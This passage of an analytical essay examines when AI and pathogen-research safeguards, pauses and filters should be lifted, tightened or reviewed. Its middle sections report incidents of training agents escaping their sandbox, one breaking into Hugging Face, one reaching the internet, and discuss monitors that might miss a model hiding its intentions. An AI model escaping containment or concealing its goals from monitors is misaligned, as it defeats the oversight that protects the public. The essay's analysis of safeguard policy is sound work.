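| OpenAI's reinforcement learning pause, summer 2026 | None announced | 14 | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Training resumed |
| Stricter controls on Astra, August 2026 | None | 25 until the determination | Further evaluation | OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating |
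| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | None announced | 11 | Repairs to the research environment | Training resumed without internet access |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model, November 2026 | At least 42 days | Too early to tell | Better security and alignment | Continues |

Only two of these measures had a deadline set in days that has now passed, and both ran over. The flu researchers' pause lasted six times as long as planned, and the US suspension has exceeded its 120 days by more than a year. Two cases are too few for a general rule, but they are a good reason not to assume that a safeguard will end on the promised date.

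The AI pauses were much shorter. OpenAI did not announce their lengths in advance, so they could not overrun. The company also loses money and ground to competitors every day it pauses, whereas an official who suspends someone else's research loses very little. A short pause can end too early, as OpenAI found in September.

Measures that let work continue last longest. Biologists accepted containment in place of the 1974 pause, and updated versions of the resulting guidelines were still in force half a century later. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards have also lasted, probably because the company can still sell a model that has filters.

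### Why safeguards outlast their reasons

Often, nobody is responsible for producing the evidence that would end the safeguard. Even when the evidence exists, officials may have no deadline for acting on it, as in the last 19 months of the 2014 pause. The laboratories whose projects NIH's own staff cleared in 2025 also could not shorten the wait, no matter how harmless their work was.

The person who lifts a safeguard also takes a greater personal risk than the person who keeps it. In the invented example, the break-even probability for the filters was 3.75% for society and 37.5% for a company that would bear only a tenth of the loss. An official who would take the full blame for a disaster but bear only a tenth of the filters' cost would keep them until the probability fell below 0.375%. Between 0.375% and 37.5%, which covers most unclear cases, the official would keep the filters and the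 company would lift them.

Another reason to keep safeguards on an AI model is that the next model is usually more capable. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. If it had spent six months proving that Opus 4 was safe without ASL-3, many customers would already have replaced the model by the time it could remove the filters. This reason is much weaker in pathogen research. An experiment on TB does not become more dangerous because someone plans a riskier one elsewhere, so a long suspension of pathogen research needs a better justification.

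### What became of the provisional ASL-3 status

Anthropic's statement about Opus 4 committed it to very little. The company said it "may" lift the safeguards, so even a clear finding would not have obliged it to do so. It promised to keep evaluating the model's CBRN abilities, but did not set a date or say what result would be good enough.

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card* again called ASL-3 "a precautionary measure" and referred readers to the Claude 4 system card for the reasons. Three months later, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities".

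That phrase sounds like confirmation, but the card's account of the release decision gives conclusions only about two higher thresholds, CBRN-4, for helping state weapons programs, and the ability to replace an entry-level AI researcher. In 2026, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident that the much more capable Mythos 5 could help people make known weapons. The company therefore seems to have dropped the word "precautionary" before it had the evidence.

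Anthropic may have settled the question for Opus 4 in a less prominent document, but the answer has hardly mattered since the 2026 rewrite. Whatever the answer, Anthropic now promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against known weapons, so a permanent rule has replaced the precaution even though nobody has confirmed the danger.

Meanwhile, the doubt had shifted to the next threshold, CBRN-4. In a trial, Opus 4.5 helped experts noticeably more than earlier models had, but the protocols they produced would still have failed because of errors. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CBRN-4 but called this less clear than it would like, partly because it knew little about how state weapons programs work. It warned that clearly ruling out that threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

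Anthropic could easily rule out the research automation threshold for models below certain scores, but Opus 4.5 had roughly reached them. The company relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could fully replace a junior researcher. Because the judgment was close, Anthropic promised sabotage reports for all clearly stronger models.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Anthropic was right to release the next model, Opus 4.6, under ASL-3, but argues that the process behind such decisions "is breaking down". Both judgements seem right. Keeping the filters was sensible because they impose little burden and the later models made them more necessary. But the exit condition played no visible part in that decision. If the same vague condition had applied to a pause, people could have lost years of work.

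### Evidence that would justify relaxing a safeguard

A stronger rule-out test would provide the most direct evidence. The trial behind the Opus 4 decision measured an uplift of 2.53, but it was too small to show that the true uplift was below the company's limit of 2.8. With the same averages and the same spread between participants, a larger trial would need almost 120 people in each group to bring the whole 95% interval below 2.8. Such a trial would be expensive but feasible.

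A negative test result would become less reliable as people found better tools and prompts for eliciting the capability. A developer that lifts a safeguard after such a result should therefore repeat the test when elicitation improves noticeably.

A developer could also show that attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In the decision rule, such evidence lowers *r*, the share of the loss that the safeguard would prevent. It has to cover the same people and the same task. A fact that anyone can find in a library meets this standard, but a rival model that answers some of the same questions may not, especially if its developer bans people who ask them. The equivalent in biology is a trait that the microbe already acquires in nature. The 1976 guidelines made an exception for drug resistance of this kind.

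OpenAI rates its models against a fixed 2021 baseline, so a model in the High biology tier stays there even if other companies release equally helpful models. OpenAI therefore has to justify any change to the safeguards separately from the rating.

Better defences in society reduce *L*, the expected loss. If screening of DNA orders, faster vaccines or repaired software cut the loss in the invented example from $10 billion to $3 billion a year, the break-even probability for the filters would rise from 3.75% to 12.5%. Evidence of better defences should measure the protection already in place. For cyberattacks, the share of important systems with the latest updates installed would be a much better guide than the number of flaws a model has found.

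Finding that a safeguard blocks many harmless requests usually justifies narrowing it rather than removing it. A company could check for this by having experts review a random sample of blocked requests from each area of biology. If nearly all the blocked questions about plant breeding were harmless, the company could relax the filter for that topic and leave it unchanged for human viruses.

A company has more reason to improve a safeguard when it bears the burden itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI does not intend to bill customers for its new monitoring, which gives the company a strong reason to look for a cheaper method. It has less reason to notice when a biologist's questions are refused, because she bears most of that burden.

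The decision to lift a pause often depends on evidence that a less restrictive safeguard works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

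This evidence is useful, but the test was easy because the engineers already knew what the agents had done. The September escape was a better test. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But that model still reached the internet, and a model that hid its intentions might have taken longer to catch. Research cited in Fortune (2026) shows that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce this danger. The tests therefore support replacing a total stop with monitored work inside a sandbox, but not removing the sandbox.

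### Review dates and reasons to tighten

| Policy | Subject of the review | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| US policy on high-risk life sciences research | The whole policy | At least every 4 years |
| US policy on high-risk life sciences research | The risk mitigation plan of an approved project | At least once a year |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The whole framework | At least once a year |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The whole framework | At least every 12 months |
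| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models | Every 6 months, with exceptions |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The risks of its models and the state of its safeguards | Every 3 to 6 months |

The US government must first review its policy by July 2030, though it can do so sooner. Four years would be a long time to keep a bad definition of "substantial risk". The yearly review of individual projects does not solve this problem, because a university committee can adjust an experiment's plan but cannot change the definition that brought the experiment under review.

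Shorter intervals can also reduce the quality of tests. Anthropic originally required a full round of model tests every three months. In 2024, after finishing one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The concern was reasonable, since some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. But six months can now span several model releases, so the company also has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

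OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exception avoids duplicate work, but customers may keep using the older model long after its successor appears.

A scheduled review does not guarantee that a policy will be ready when a company needs it. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026. OpenAI rated Astra Critical two weeks later, apparently before a new version was ready.

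A company should need less evidence to tighten safeguards than to relax them, because it can undo a needless restriction but can't undo a disaster. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reassesses a model covered by EU law if it has reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. A serious incident, further training or a new connection to other systems could provide such grounds.

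Google DeepMind also ties reviews to events. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company now also requires this review before large-scale internal use. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels", which should help it notice less extreme risks earlier. These lower levels give staff more time to tighten safeguards, provided that reaching one leads to a specific action.

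### Loosening safeguards because competitors lack them

A company may also want to drop a safeguard because a competitor does without it, even though the danger has not decreased. Under strict conditions, OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards in response, but they must stay more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the clause as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, which is a fair warning about where the clause could lead.

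In a passage that has received less attention, OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the public evidence about how those companies protect them, when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. This is part of the ordinary procedure, so it does not require a public announcement. If a rival's carelessness leads the group to accept a slightly weaker filter from the start, outsiders may not see that as a reduction they can question. OpenAI could reply that any real reduction would have to meet the stricter conditions.

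If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high but argues that its own models add little, its rules require it to describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', what role the comparison played, what benefits justify going ahead, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. These disclosures would make a weak argument easier to challenge, but the rules do not specify how small the contribution must be.

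The best argument for such clauses is still that attackers can switch to an unprotected model. Legitimate users tired of refusals and delays might switch too, which would leave the careful company with less money for safety research and less influence over industry standards.

Small increases in risk add up. If five developers each add 5% to the total risk and each decides that 5% is not meaningful, together they add 25%. The least careful company can also set the standard for everyone. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 90% of attacks, another's stop 60%, and a third publishes an equally capable model with no safeguards. If the first two only have to do better than the third, both could weaken their safeguards until they stop almost no attacks. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the company's own estimate of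 that risk.

A rival's model may also be a poor substitute. An attacker might need the more capable model for the hardest step, or may not know how to run an open one.

The US policy on pathogen research has no comparable exception. The government encourages every country to stop dangerous gain-of-function research, but does not promise to lift its funding ban if others continue. Keeping a ban regardless of what others do is easier for a government than for a company, because a government does not lose customers to foreign laboratories that make dangerous viruses.

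In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, even though Anthropic argued, according to Axios, that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. This suggests that competition does not always weaken safeguards, but a six-month pause would test a company's resolve far more.

### Writing the exit condition on the first day

In May 2025, Anthropic could have promised to run a trial of Opus 4 with 120 people per group within six months, and to narrow the filters if the whole interval fell below 2.8. It could also have promised to publish the result either way and to decide in advance whether the next model would start under the same protections. A condition like this needs answers to the following questions:

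1. Which threshold is in doubt, and what result would rule it out?
2. Who must produce that result, by what date, and with what budget?
3. Who decides, and does that person bear both the cost of the safeguard and the blame for lifting it?
4. Does the safeguard lapse or continue if nobody decides by the deadline?
5. Which parts can resume early, and what lesser safeguard would make that possible?
6. Who records the harm that the safeguard does, such as refused questions or stopped projects?
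7. Does the next model or experiment inherit the safeguard?
8. Can a competitor's behavior change the safeguard, and if so, how far?
9. What new evidence would bring the safeguard back after someone lifts it?
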